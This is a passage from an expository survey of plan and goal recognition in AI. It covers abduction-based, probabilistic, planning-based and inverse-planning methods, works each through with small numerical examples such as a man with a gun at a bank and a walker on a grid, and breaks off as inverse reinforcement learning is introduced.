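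With this flexibility, the number of consistent ways to group n observations into activities is on the order of 2ⁿ in the worst case, which is more than a million for 20 observations. Kautz suggested a stronger assumption, that each new action continues the agent's most recent activity whenever possible. The number of groupings then grows only in proportion to the number of observations. He said all earlier recognisers had used some version of this assumption. However, it suits a person who finishes one task at a time better than one who keeps switching between tasks.

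Counting activities also makes the answer depend on how the library is organised. If its author had added "preparing for a hunting weekend", which includes getting a gun and getting cash from the bank, the innocent explanation would involve only one activity and tie with robbery. Kautz doubted that people could always say which activities are top-level, and suggested that "stay alive" might be the only one. In that case, as with Hobbs and Gordon's goal of thriving, every explanation would have one top-level activity, and counting would not help to choose between them.

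### Paying for each assumption

*Interpretation As Abduction* (Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues, 1993) describes weighted abduction, a method for understanding text in general that they developed in the TACITUS project at the research institute SRI. The program tries to prove that a text is true from what the writer and reader both know, and it assumes whatever it cannot prove. It can assume almost anything, but each assumption adds a penalty, and the best interpretation is the proof with the lowest total penalty. *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription* (Appelt and Pollack, 1992) applied the method to explaining what people do, and argued that it suits reasoning about mental states.

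Each observation starts with a penalty, which applies if the program accepts the observation without explaining it. If the program assumes an explanation instead, it multiplies the penalty by the weight of the rule that links the explanation to the observation. Suppose that leaving an action unexplained has a penalty of 10, and that the rule from hunting to getting a gun has a weight of 0.5. Assuming that the man is hunting then has a penalty of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Suppose also that the rule from cashing a cheque to going to the bank has a weight of 0.3, and that both rules about robbery have a weight of 0.9. All these numbers are invented.

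| Explanation of the gun and the bank | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation for either | 10 + 10 | 20 |
| Hunting, with the bank unexplained | 5 + 10 | 15 |
| Robbery | 9, paid once | 9 |
| Hunting and cashing a cheque | 5 + 3 | 8 |

The program counts the cost of assuming robbery only once because both actions need that assumption. If it counted the cost twice, the total would be 18. Sharing assumptions favours explanations that connect several actions, as Kautz's count does. If all the weights were 0.6, robbery would cost 6 and the pair of innocent plans would cost 12. With the weights in the table, however, the two innocent plans together cost less than robbery.

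A rule can also give each of its conditions a weight, which is multiplied by the cost of leaving the action unexplained. Suppose that cost is 10 for Pat's drive, and one rule explains the drive by two conditions, that he wants to meet Chris and that he has heard Chris is at the store, each with a weight of 0.6. Assuming both has a cost of 12, so the program does better to leave the drive unexplained. If it is already known that Pat wants to meet Chris, the program has to assume only the other condition, at a cost of 6. A second rule explains the drive by a lack of milk, with a weight of 0.8 and so a cost of 8. The program would therefore infer that Pat was trying to meet Chris if his wish to meet Chris was already known, and otherwise that he was out of milk. The "etc" conditions in Hobbs and Gordon's axioms are a natural place to put such costs.

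Letting the program leave an action unexplained also helps with the man on the security camera who scratches his ear. If ignoring the scratch carries a penalty of 1 and the lowest-penalty plan that includes it carries a penalty of 4, the program ignores the scratch. Kautz's theory doesn't allow this, because every step has to belong to an activity.

But the result depends heavily on the numbers. If the weights for robbery were 0.7 instead of 0.9, its cost would be 7 and it would be the preferred explanation. Kautz raised this problem with an earlier version of the method. Nobody had shown how to generate the costs automatically or given a theoretical reason for combining them in a particular way.

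Researchers have since tested abductive methods on larger sets of examples than PAM's handful of stories. The program Accel inferred characters' plans from 50 short narratives and used the same general method to diagnose 50 patients with brain damage from strokes. Raghavan, Singla and Mooney combined abduction with probability by adapting two formal languages designed for deduction, and compared the results with existing methods on three sets of plan-recognition problems. One of these approaches learns its parameters from examples, which partly answers the complaint about where the numbers come from.

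### Why the simplest explanation may not be the likeliest

Few people rob banks, and Kautz's preference for a single activity takes no account of this. Suppose that on a given day the chance that this man is robbing a bank is 0.00001, the chance that he is hunting is 0.01, and the chance that he is cashing a cheque is 0.1. Suppose also that the plans are independent and that he certainly carries out every step of any plan he has. Then:

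P(robbery) = 0.00001

P(hunting and cashing a cheque) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

The explanation with two plans is 100 times more likely than the one with a single plan, robbery. The trip to the bank is still evidence of a robbery, because it raises the probability from about 0.1%, when the observer has seen only the gun, to about 1%. Kautz's program, however, would treat the robbery as established.

Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999) note in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* that ranking explanations by probability still favors simple ones when the plans are equally common. If each plan had a probability of 0.01, one plan would be 100 times more likely than two independent plans.

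The costs in weighted abduction can also be interpreted in terms of probability. If the cost of an assumption is the negative base-10 logarithm of its probability, robbery costs 5, hunting costs 2 and cashing a cheque costs 1. Adding costs then corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so an explanation that costs 3 is 10² = 100 times as probable as one that costs 5. But a program that searches for the lowest-cost proof still finds only one explanation. A program that uses probabilities can add up the probabilities of many unlikely explanations that involve the same goal, and may find that the goal is quite likely.

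Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, use rules to turn a knowledge base of facts about the world into a Bayesian network. Each node in the network stands for a statement that may be true or false, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false causes. In the gun example, arrows run from hunting and robbery to getting a gun, and from robbery and cashing a cheque to going to the bank. The program marks the observed actions as true and calculates the probability of each plan.

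If the observer then learns that the man is going hunting, the probability of robbery falls from about 1% to about 0.01%. Hunting explains the gun, so the gun is no longer evidence of a robbery. His trip to the bank is still some evidence, but people go to banks much more often to cash cheques than to rob them.

Kautz thought that a language that can describe infinitely many plans would cause trouble for this approach, because a program cannot make a node for every person, shop and street. Robert Goldman and Eugene Charniak wrote a program that builds the network as it reads, which they describe in *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (1990). The program first produces statements about the words in a sentence and their grammatical relations. It then adds possible explanations to the network and recalculates the part that these additions may affect. If it reads that Jack went to a liquor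 store, it doesn't need nodes to explain his death, because it hasn't read that he died.

*Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (1989) reports that its program worked on simple English stories, but that evaluating the Bayesian networks took too long to be practical. Calculating probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every network. Adding a few more characters and plans can therefore make a manageable calculation unmanageable.

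Their title also points to a difficulty with the prior probabilities, which apply before the observer has seen anything. The numbers for the man with the gun apply to real life, but they should be different in a story, where a gun is usually there for a reason. Robbery would need a prior above 0.001 to be more likely than the innocent explanation, and it probably has one in crime fiction.

Huber, Durfee and Wellman (1994), in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition*, considered where the probabilities for choosing between explanations could come from. They worked on teams of agents designed or trained alike, so an observer can reuse its own plans to recognise what a team-mate is doing. Their method converts plans written for a planner into a Bayesian network before the observer sees any actions. In their military example, two agents take turns, one moving forward while the other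 hides and keeps watch.

The planner's rules supply the structure of the network but not the probabilities. A designer can estimate these, count how often an action appears among the plans for a goal, or record what agents do. If there is no information, the designer can treat the alternatives as equally likely, but for the man with the gun, this would bring back the preference for robbery. Counting plans in the library has a similar weakness, since robbery might appear there as often as hunting just because the library's author found it interesting.

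Huber and colleagues also distinguish between an action and the evidence for it. An observer may see clearly that an agent has entered a grove of trees but be less sure that it went there to hide. Their network has a separate node for the evidence, so uncertainty about the action carries through to the inferred goal, whereas Kautz's program accepts each reported action as a fact.

A good estimate of the probabilities can still produce the wrong answer. In *Knowledge About Planning*, Horton and Hirst give a dialogue in which Ann asks where Computer Science 104 meets. Bob tells her the room but adds that the class is full, and Ann replies that she teaches it. Bob correctly inferred that she planned to go to the classroom but was wrong about why. His guess was reasonable, because far more students than teachers ask that question. A program that had kept teaching as an unlikely possibility could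 change its answer as soon as Ann replied, while one that had kept only one explanation would first have to find its mistake.

### Learning from what the agent has not done

Charniak and Goldman's networks describe which plans could include the observed actions, but not how an agent carries them out. Suppose two plans begin with the same steps, but one has a further step that the agent still hasn't taken after an hour. Most people would begin to doubt that the agent was following that plan. Goldman and colleagues argued that earlier recognisers couldn't reason this way because they couldn't represent an action that had not happened yet. Those recognisers could record only that nobody had reported the action, or that it had not happened and never would.

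They therefore modelled how an agent carries out its plans. The agent first chooses one or more goals and a method for each. These choices determine a pending set, which contains every action the agent could take next. The agent repeatedly picks an action from this set and performs it. Each time, that action leaves the set, the others remain, and any action whose earlier steps are now complete is added. To recognise a plan, the program works backwards from the actions it observed to choices that would have produced them.

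The model needs probabilities for which goals the agent adopts, which methods it chooses, and which pending action it takes next. Goldman and colleagues generally treated the alternatives as equally likely in their examples, though the model doesn't require this. An agent can mix steps from several plans in any permitted order, because the steps are all in the same pending set.

Their main example is an operator on a space station. She can produce more power by opening panel 1 and starting generator B. She can produce more oxygen by taking the same two steps and then starting the oxygen generator. To raise the temperature, she checks it and then turns up the thermostat.

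Suppose the observer knows that she wants to raise the temperature and must only decide whether she also wants power or oxygen. She opens the panel and starts generator B, which fits both goals equally well. Next she checks the temperature. If she wants power, starting the generator completed that plan, so checking the temperature is her only pending action and has probability 1. If she wants oxygen, starting the oxygen generator is also pending, so the probability is 1/2. The same probabilities apply when she then turns up the thermostat. Together, these two actions have a probability of 1 if she wants power and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 if she wants oxygen, so power is now four times as likely as oxygen, at 80%.

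Goldman and colleagues' own calculation also allows her to want both power and oxygen, and to use other methods.

| Actions observed | Probability that she wants more power | Probability that she wants more oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Opens panel 1 and starts generator B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Then checks the temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Then turns up the thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The last two actions are unrelated to power or oxygen, but they matter because the operator could have started the oxygen generator each time and did something else.

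How much a missing step should count against a plan depends on how people choose what to do next. If the oxygen generator could not start until generator B had warmed up for ten minutes, an observer would learn very little from the delay, and a model that treated the step as available would wrongly lower the probability of oxygen. Goldman and colleagues suggested that an action might become more likely the longer it has been pending. If so, a long delay would be stronger evidence against the plan than it is in their example.

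Their model can also account for circumstances. If the crew is preparing for a spacewalk, the operator is more likely to want power, and if she has noticed a drop in oxygen, she probably wants more of it. The model doesn't require every action to have a further purpose. Operators often glance at a reading when they have nothing else to do, so the program can allow for the possibility that she is only checking the temperature. Otherwise, it might turn up the heating to help her, on the assumption that she wanted to raise the temperature.

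A program that helps its user also changes what it observes. In an example from Goldman and colleagues, an operator's first step could belong to either of two plans, and the program gives each a probability of 0.67. If the operator then takes the next step of one plan, that plan becomes certain and the other falls to 0.33. But if the program takes the step for her, the plan's probability stays at 0.67, because she has revealed nothing new about her goals. The program does now predict the step after it, because that step has become possible. Goldman and colleagues took this distinction between observing an action and performing it from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Without it, a program could carry out step after step for the user and treat its own actions as proof that it had inferred the right plan.

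They offered a formal model with a demonstration program and did not claim that the program was efficient. Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman developed it into a recogniser called PHATT. Albrecht and Stone describe their plans as trees in which some branches are steps that the agent must complete and others are alternatives from which it chooses. When PHATT observes an action, it extends its existing explanations by adding the action to a plan already in progress or starting a new one. It gives each explanation a weight by multiplying the probabilities of the choices it involves. The probability of a goal g, given the observations O, is then:

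P(g | O) = total weight of the explanations of O that include g ÷ total weight of all explanations of O

The program therefore has to keep many explanations at once. If every new action could extend each explanation in three ways, ten actions would produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 explanations. *SLIM* (2017) describes a later recogniser, YAPPR, which is more efficient than its predecessor but reports only the probabilities of the goals, not the plans. Kabanza and colleagues extended it to calculate upper and lower bounds on those probabilities, so it could discard some possible plans. Goal probabilities are enough for a program that only needs to know what the operator wants, but a program that will carry out her next step needs the plan.

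Another approach treats actions like words in a sentence and uses a grammar to work out which plans they belong to. This is difficult because people do not always finish one plan before starting another. Two plans of five steps each can be mixed together in 252 ways while keeping each plan's steps in order, and three such plans can be mixed in 756,756 ways. Goldman and colleagues pointed out that even a single plan makes the grammar much larger if its steps can occur in different orders.

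Pynadath and Wellman (2000), in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, developed a grammar whose rules depend on the state of the world. They thought Charniak and Goldman's networks suited stories, which report a limited number of events, but would become unmanageable for an observer that keeps watching. A dynamic Bayesian network keeps only recent events and a summary of earlier ones, but Pynadath and Wellman say even this is often too slow for plan recognition.

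### When the right plan is not in the library

Suppose the man has bought an antique pistol and is taking it to his safe-deposit box at the bank. None of the four activities in Kautz's library describes what he is doing, but Kautz's program would deduce that he was robbing the bank. With the numbers used earlier, weighted abduction and probability would both lead to the conclusion that he was going hunting and cashing a cheque, with a probability of about 99%. That probability is relative only to the other explanations in the library.

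Horton and Hirst explain that the knowledge an observer needs depends on how it represents plans. In Kautz's rules, an activity implies its steps. The rules can leave out some of the steps, but they have to cover every activity that might include the steps the observer sees. If the steps imply the activity instead, the rules can leave out activities, but each rule has to list enough steps to guarantee its activity. For instance, passing an exemption exam is enough to get credit for a course, and that rule is true even if there are other ways to get credit. However, a recogniser usually needs to infer an activity from only some of its steps, and such a rule does not allow this.

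Kautz suggested a partial remedy for mistakes. The library can include an activity called "Error", with a version for each observable action, so that the program can treat an action that fits no proper plan as a slip. A program that uses probabilities could similarly include "some other plan". If an unlisted plan that included both getting the gun and going to the bank had a prior probability of 0.0005, its probability after the observations would be about a third. The observer would then have a reason to be careful, but it would not know what the man was likely to do next. The library's author would also have to estimate how often people do things that the author has not thought of.

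*Recognizing the Goals of Uninspectable Agents* compares how two goal recognisers, PANDA and AToM, perform when they know less about the agent they are observing. In one test, set in the computer game Minecraft, PANDA did slightly better than AToM with complete knowledge of the agent's internal workings. As the researchers removed that knowledge, PANDA became less accurate, while AToM continued to recognise nearly all the goals. A recogniser's high score with complete knowledge may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will do with an unfamiliar agent.

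Adding plans helps only with behaviour that somebody has foreseen. To recognise the trip to the safe-deposit box without a stored plan for it, a program would have to work out from the man's possible goals and actions why he might take a gun to a bank.

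## Recognising goals with a planner instead of a plan library

A planner can do this if the observer gives it the actions open to the man, such as locking something in a safe-deposit box, and a list of the goals he might have. Nobody has to foresee that a person might take a gun to a bank to store it, as long as having the gun in storage is one of the listed goals.

Ramírez and Geffner gave this approach its standard form in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009). In *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016), they showed that a program can translate an existing plan library into a set of actions for the planner, so the library can still be used.

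### Goals that the observed actions serve at no extra cost

The 2009 method assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and always follows an optimal plan for its goal. It keeps a candidate goal only if an optimal plan for that goal contains the observed actions in the order they occurred. The plan may contain other actions, so the observer does not need to see everything the agent does.

In one example, somebody has to rearrange a tower of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees three moves: lifting T off A, lifting R off E, and picking T up from the table. Each word takes at least 14 moves to build. A plan for "tray" that includes the three observed moves still takes 14, but such plans for the other two words take more, so the method keeps only "tray".

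Ordinary planners don't take observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner added a marker to the planning problem for each observed action. A marker becomes true only when the agent performs that action after all the earlier observed actions. The planner first finds a lowest-cost plan for a candidate goal alone, then a lowest-cost plan that achieves the goal and makes all the markers true. The goal remains a candidate if the two plans have the same cost.

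Finding optimal plans is slow. In tests with about 20 possible words, the exact method took roughly 20 minutes or more per problem, while a rough estimate made without search took about a third of a second. When the observer saw a tenth of the agent's actions, the goals that the quick method kept overlapped by 76% with those that the exact method kept. The overlap rose to 94% when the observer saw all the actions. These percentages measure agreement between the methods, not success in finding the agent's real goal.

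### Turning extra cost into a probability

The 2009 method can reject the right goal because of a single wasted step. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) describes an agent who wanders across a grid towards one of six destinations. His path doesn't fit a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method would reject all six, including the one he eventually reaches, whereas the 2010 method ranks them.

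For each goal G, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observations O and the cheapest plan that doesn't. A plan counts as not including them if it leaves out or reorders at least one observed action. The difference between the two costs is:

D(G) = cost of G with O − cost of G without O

Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of a plan falls exponentially as its cost rises. The ratio of the probability of seeing O to the probability of not seeing it is then exp(−b × D(G)). Since the two probabilities must add up to 1:

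P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(b × D(G)))

The positive number b sets how strictly the observer expects the agent to avoid extra cost. If b is close to 0, every goal has a likelihood of about one half and the observations hardly matter. If b is large, even a small detour sharply lowers a goal's likelihood. Bayes' rule then multiplies each likelihood by the goal's prior probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

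Suppose a woman starts at the south-west corner of an open square, at (0,0). She might be going to A at (4,0), B at (4,4) or C at (0,4), each equally likely beforehand. She moves one unit at a time, never diagonally, each step costs 1, and b = 1. The observer knows where each step starts and ends. She first takes two steps east.

| After two steps east | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route with these steps | 4 | 8 | 8 |
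| Cheapest route without them | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| D | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Likelihood | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the goal | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The only shortest route to A runs straight along the southern edge, so avoiding these two steps would make her walk 2 steps further. She could reach B in just as few steps by setting off north. If she were going to C, she would have walked two steps the wrong way and would have to retrace them.

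She then takes one step north.

| After one more step north | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route with these steps | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Cheapest route without them | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Likelihood | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the goal | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

B is now well ahead, but A keeps almost a fifth of the probability, because people do sometimes step out of their way.

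The method compares only the single best plan of each kind and ignores how many other plans are equally good, which affects these numbers. B has 70 shortest routes, and only 15 of them begin with two steps east. If the woman always chose at random among shortest routes, the chance of her starting this way would be 15/70, or 0.21, on the way to B and 1 on the way to A. The probability of A after two steps would then be 82% instead of 63%. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge the approximation. They consider it reasonable when better plans are much more likely than worse ones and when the best plan of each kind is unique or one of the two is better than the other. The approximation fits an open grid poorly because many routes there are equally short.

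### A simpler subtraction

Finding the lowest-cost plan that avoids the observations is awkward for a planner. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina replaced that plan's cost with the lowest cost of any plan, whether or not it avoids the observations. Their later paper, *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (2019), explains that the idea comes from the 2009 method. Ramírez and Geffner considered it again in 2010 but rejected it.

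After the woman's first two steps, the simpler difference is 4 − 4 = 0 for A, 8 − 8 = 0 for B and 8 − 4 = 4 for C. A and B each have a probability of 0.49, and C has 0.02. After she steps north, the differences are 2, 0 and 4, the same as before, and the probabilities are also the same.

Masters and Sardina proved that the two measures differ only when every optimal route to a goal contains the observations, as is true of A after the first two steps. The original measure favours A because anyone taking an optimal route there had to take those steps, while the simpler one depends only on whether the steps were wasted. Ramírez and Geffner preferred the original because a goal that makes the observed steps necessary predicts them better than a goal that merely allows them.

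Masters and Sardina replied that the original measure doesn't apply this principle consistently. In one of their examples, one goal has two shortest routes and another has 3,003, and the observed steps lie on a shortest route to both. The steps are much better evidence for the first goal, yet the original measure gives both goals a difference of 0, because it favours a goal with a single shortest route but gives no advantage to one with only two.

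They also argued that the case hardly matters in practice. It never came up in the scenarios they generated at random, and when they built one on purpose, the favoured goal got a probability of 0.342 and the other two 0.329 each. But the size of that gap depends on b. The reported figures correspond to a b of about 0.04, and with b = 1 the same costs would give 0.47 and 0.27. Single best routes are also more common in streets and corridors than on open ground. In a maze with only one route to the goal, their version of the original calculation failed because the cost of avoiding the observations is infinite. The formula above gives a likelihood of 1 in this case.

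The simpler measure is faster. On maps of connected rooms, the original measure took at least four times as long, and more than ten times as long in some tests.

Masters and Sardina also showed that an observer can rank destinations knowing only where the agent started and where it is now. For each goal, the observer takes the agent's remaining distance to the goal and subtracts the goal's distance from the start. At (2,1), the woman is 3 steps from A, 5 from B and 5 from C, which gives 3 − 4 = −1, 5 − 8 = −3 and 5 − 4 = 1. From lowest to highest, the order is B, A, C, the same as before. The number of steps she has already taken is the same for every goal, so it can't affect the order.

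An airport could use this to work out in advance where in the terminal a particular gate becomes the most likely destination, and watch only those places. The result also shows a limit of the measure, which would rank the destinations the same way for a traveller who went up to gate 12, looked at the screen and turned back as for one who reached the same spot directly, though most people would treat the visit to the gate as informative. The proof also assumes that only location matters. If the traveller needed a boarding pass and had picked one up on the way, her position alone would not show that she had it.

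### Inverse planning and human judgements

Cognitive scientists developed a closely related method to explain how people understand one another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from studies in which infants of 6 to 12 months expected a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal. They propose that observers have a model of how a roughly rational agent plans, and invert it with Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal from its actions.

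In their model, the probability of each move is proportional to exp(−b × expected cost), where the cost includes the rest of the journey. The likelihood of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The observer must therefore calculate the value of every move from every position for every goal, and must see the path without gaps. Ramírez and Geffner, who developed their method independently, point out that it requires neither these calculations nor a path observed without gaps.

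To test the idea, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three marked goals. They told the participants that the dot was an intelligent alien that scientists had filmed on its way to a goal. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the others were by comparison. The 99 animations differed in the dot's path, the position of one goal and whether a wall had a gap in it.

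Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. In the first, the agent has one goal throughout, so any detour counts as a mistake. In the second, the agent may change its goal after any move. In the third, it may have a subgoal on the way, as when a woman runs back to post a letter. The fourth is a rule of thumb based only on the latest move, which takes the agent's goal to be whatever it was heading towards. They treated this as an extreme version of the second model, with a new goal drawn after every move.

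The example of the woman in the square shows how three of these models differ. The figures below are calculated with b = 1 and without the diagonal moves that the mazes allowed, on the assumption that a change of goal means drawing one of the three goals at random.

| After two steps east and one north | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 25% chance of a new goal after each move | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
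| Latest move only | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If her goal is fixed, her two steps east nearly rule out C. If she can change her mind, she may have been going to A at first and then decided on C. The rule of thumb ignores the steps east and can't distinguish B from C. The fixed-goal model also gives A twice the probability that Ramírez and Geffner's formula did, even though b is 1 in both. In their formula, b applies to the cost of a whole plan, while here it applies to each choice of move, so the same value means something different in each.

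In this experiment, the model that best matched people's ratings gave the goal a 25% chance of changing after each move. Participants were unsure at the start of a path and grew more confident as it went on. When the dot began to move round a wall, they rated two goals beyond it about equally. If the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to one of those goals, they rated that goal lower as soon as the dot passed the gap. They were taking into account a route the dot could have used but didn't, which a rule based only on the direction of the last move would leave out.

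In two further experiments, people judged what an agent's goal had been at an earlier point in its path, after seeing more of the path, or predicted where the agent would go next. Baker and colleagues concluded that people infer goals approximately rationally and can think of goals in more than one form, at least in these simple displays. The cover story gave participants much of what a real observer has to work out. They knew the dot was an agent with a goal, and they could see all the candidate goals marked on the screen.

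The models also assume that the agent can see the whole maze, but a dot that moves past a gap might not have noticed it. Ramírez and Geffner similarly assume that agent and observer both know the starting situation completely. Both methods would wrongly infer that Hobbs and Gordon's Pat is driving to the store to meet Chris, because that is the most efficient way to meet Chris, even though Pat doesn't know Chris is there. Planners that track what an agent believes can avoid this mistake, but they work only on much smaller problems.

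### When planning takes too long

The 2010 method needs two plans for every candidate goal. The block-word tests had 20 goals, so the planner had to solve 40 problems before the method could rank the goals. The table gives some of Ramírez and Geffner's results for these tests. One planner always found an optimal plan, and a "greedy" one stopped at the first plan it found.

| Share of the agent's actions seen | Cheapest-plan planner: time | Cheapest-plan planner: real goal ranked top | Greedy planner: time | Greedy planner: real goal ranked top |
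|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,184 s | 100% | 53 s | 0% |
| 50% | 1,423 s | 100% | 53 s | 54% |
| 100% | 2,100 s | 100% | 53 s | 73% |

The perfect scores in the third column include ties. With a tenth of the actions, an average of six goals tied for first place, and the real goal was one of them. The greedy planner did badly because the method subtracts one plan's cost from another's, and an inefficient plan on either side can reverse the result. It did much better on problems with fewer goals. On a task about moving keys through a grid, it ranked the real goal first every time when given 30% of the actions, and took about five seconds.

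An observer who watches continuously has to repeat the calculation after every action. With 5 goals and 20 observations, the original method calls the planner 2 × 5 × 20 = 200 times. The simpler subtraction needs to find each goal's optimal plan only once, so it makes 5 + 5 × 20 = 105 calls. Even that is too many for a robot that has to judge where another robot is going while both are moving. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) reports that computing the probability of one observation under one goal can take many minutes for realistic trajectories, and proposes a method that makes no planner calls while the agent is moving.

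A recogniser can avoid most of the planning by using landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) extract the landmarks for each goal once, at the start, and then check how many the agent has reached.

In one of their examples, a person is stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD, with D at the bottom. We can simplify the example to four landmarks per word: D is on the table, the middle letter is on D, the person is holding the top letter, and the top letter is in place. The observer sees the person put D on the table, stack E on it and pick up R. Three of RED's four landmarks have then been reached, two of BED's and one of SAD's, so the scores are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A second version of the score gives more weight to landmarks that few other goals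 share. Suppose each landmark's weight is one divided by the number of words that need it. Holding R then gets full weight because only RED requires it, and the scores become 0.65, 0.29 and 0.10.

Pereira and colleagues report that their methods were substantially faster than earlier ones and at least comparable in accuracy. An observer can also use landmarks to discard unlikely goals before applying a slower method to the rest. But landmarks help only where a goal has unavoidable steps. In the open square, the woman can walk around every point between the start and A, so A's only landmarks are the start and A itself. The observer would learn nothing from counting them until she arrived.

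Linear programming can also estimate costs. It minimises a sum, here the total cost of the agent's actions, subject to a set of simple constraints. The variables are the number of times the agent performs each action, and the order of the actions is ignored. One constraint is that the agent must arrive at each place as often as it leaves, apart from the start and the destination. The observer then requires every observed action to occur at least as often as it was seen, solves the problem again, and takes the increase in cost as evidence against the goal. This is usually much faster than running a planner because it doesn't require finding a workable sequence of actions.

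Ignoring order can make the estimate too low. Suppose the observer misses the woman's first moves and sees only one step, from (3,4) to (4,4). If she is going to A, she must walk 7 steps to reach (3,4), take the observed step, and walk 4 more, for a total of 12. A linear program with only these constraints would give a total of 6. It would count four steps straight to A, plus a separate loop made of the observed step and a step back, even though the route to A never reaches that loop. Extra constraints can remove some such errors, but they require more computation.

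### Agents who plan badly

Faster planning doesn't help if the agent plans poorly. The exponential formula allows for mistakes, but it treats them as random departures from the best plan, and real mistakes often have a pattern. The formula can also make an observer more confident about an agent who is behaving strangely. Suppose the woman's path gives D = 0 for one goal and 4 for another. With b = 1, the first goal gets 96.5%. If she wanders until the differences are 20 and 24, it gets 98.2%, even though her path fits both goals very badly. To address this, Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, measured how far the agent's behaviour departs from the best plan and adjusted the observer's confidence accordingly.

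Some mistakes make the goal unreachable. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It should first collect two more keys, but it uses its only key on the nearest door and gets stuck. No plan that includes opening that door can reach the gem, so the cost of reaching it that way is infinite, and the 2010 formula gives the agent's true goal a likelihood of 0.

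Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model an agent that looks only part of the way ahead. It searches until it has considered a limited number of situations, carries out the most promising partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The limit varies at random. In their formula, q is the chance of continuing after each situation, and r is the number of times the random draw must come up "stop" before the search ends. If q is 0.95 and r is 2, the agent considers 38 situations on average. The order in which it explores options is also partly random. Given one option with an estimated total cost of 8 and another with a cost of 10, a careful agent might explore the lower-cost option first 88% of the time, and a careless one only 60%.

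The recogniser, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, works backwards through this process:

1. It creates a set of hypotheses, each with a goal drawn from the prior and a partial plan for it.
2. When a new observation arrives, it gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted it and less to the others.
3. It extends a partial plan only when the plan runs out or the agent does something unexpected, which keeps the amount of planning low.
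4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weak ones. It also tries out new goals and revised plans, so that a goal it dropped too early can come back.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it starts with 100 hypotheses for the blue gem and 100 for a red one. In 30 of the blue-gem hypotheses, the agent searches so briefly that it opens the wrong door, and only 2 of the red-gem hypotheses lead to that door. If the agent opens that door, the probability that its goal is the blue gem is 30/32, or 94%, so a failed plan can identify a goal.

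Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found in experiments that their method was more accurate than a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, often with orders of magnitude less computation. Its inferences also changed at points where people's did, such as when the agent turned back for a forgotten key. This partly answers Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka's complaint that recognisers, unlike toddlers, could not make sense of failed actions. But the observer now needs a correct model of how the agent fails. A model of limited search can explain the actions of someone who doesn't look far enough ahead, but it works much less well for someone who avoids a short cut out of habit or because it goes past a former employer's house.

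### Goals that nobody listed

All these methods still need a set of candidate goals, because a planner can find plans that no library contains but can't generate the goals themselves. Listing every possible goal is impractical even in the lettered-blocks domain, where any word in the dictionary might be the target.

A program can instead propose goals while it watches. If someone has put E on top of D, it could suggest words that end in "ed", then use a planner to rule out those that would have made some of the earlier moves pointless. Suggesting words this way takes little computation and leaves the planner only a short list to check.

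Rational Inverse Reasoning, a method published in 2025 for teaching robots by demonstration, divides the work between a vision-language model and a planner. The vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, generates possible explanations of what the person in a demonstration is doing. Each explanation is a short program specifying a goal, its subtasks and any restrictions on how to carry them out. The planner then estimates how likely the demonstration would be if that program were correct, and the system uses these scores to revise the explanations. If someone puts two red cups on a tray, the explanations might include "put all the red things on the tray" and "put two cups on the tray". If the person reached past a nearer blue cup to get a red one, the planner can give the second explanation a lower score.

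The robot can then apply the inferred program to a table with different objects on it, where copying the person's movements would fail. Nobody has to write the list of goals in advance, but the planner can only score goals that the network proposes, so the right goal can still be missing.

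## Inferring rewards when no list of goals is given

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does not need a list of goals. The observer assumes that each situation is worth some amount to the agent, and estimates those amounts from what the agent does. If a man keeps going to a café, an IRL program estimates how much being there is worth to him compared with being elsewhere, without having to determine whether he wants coffee, company or somewhere warm to sit.

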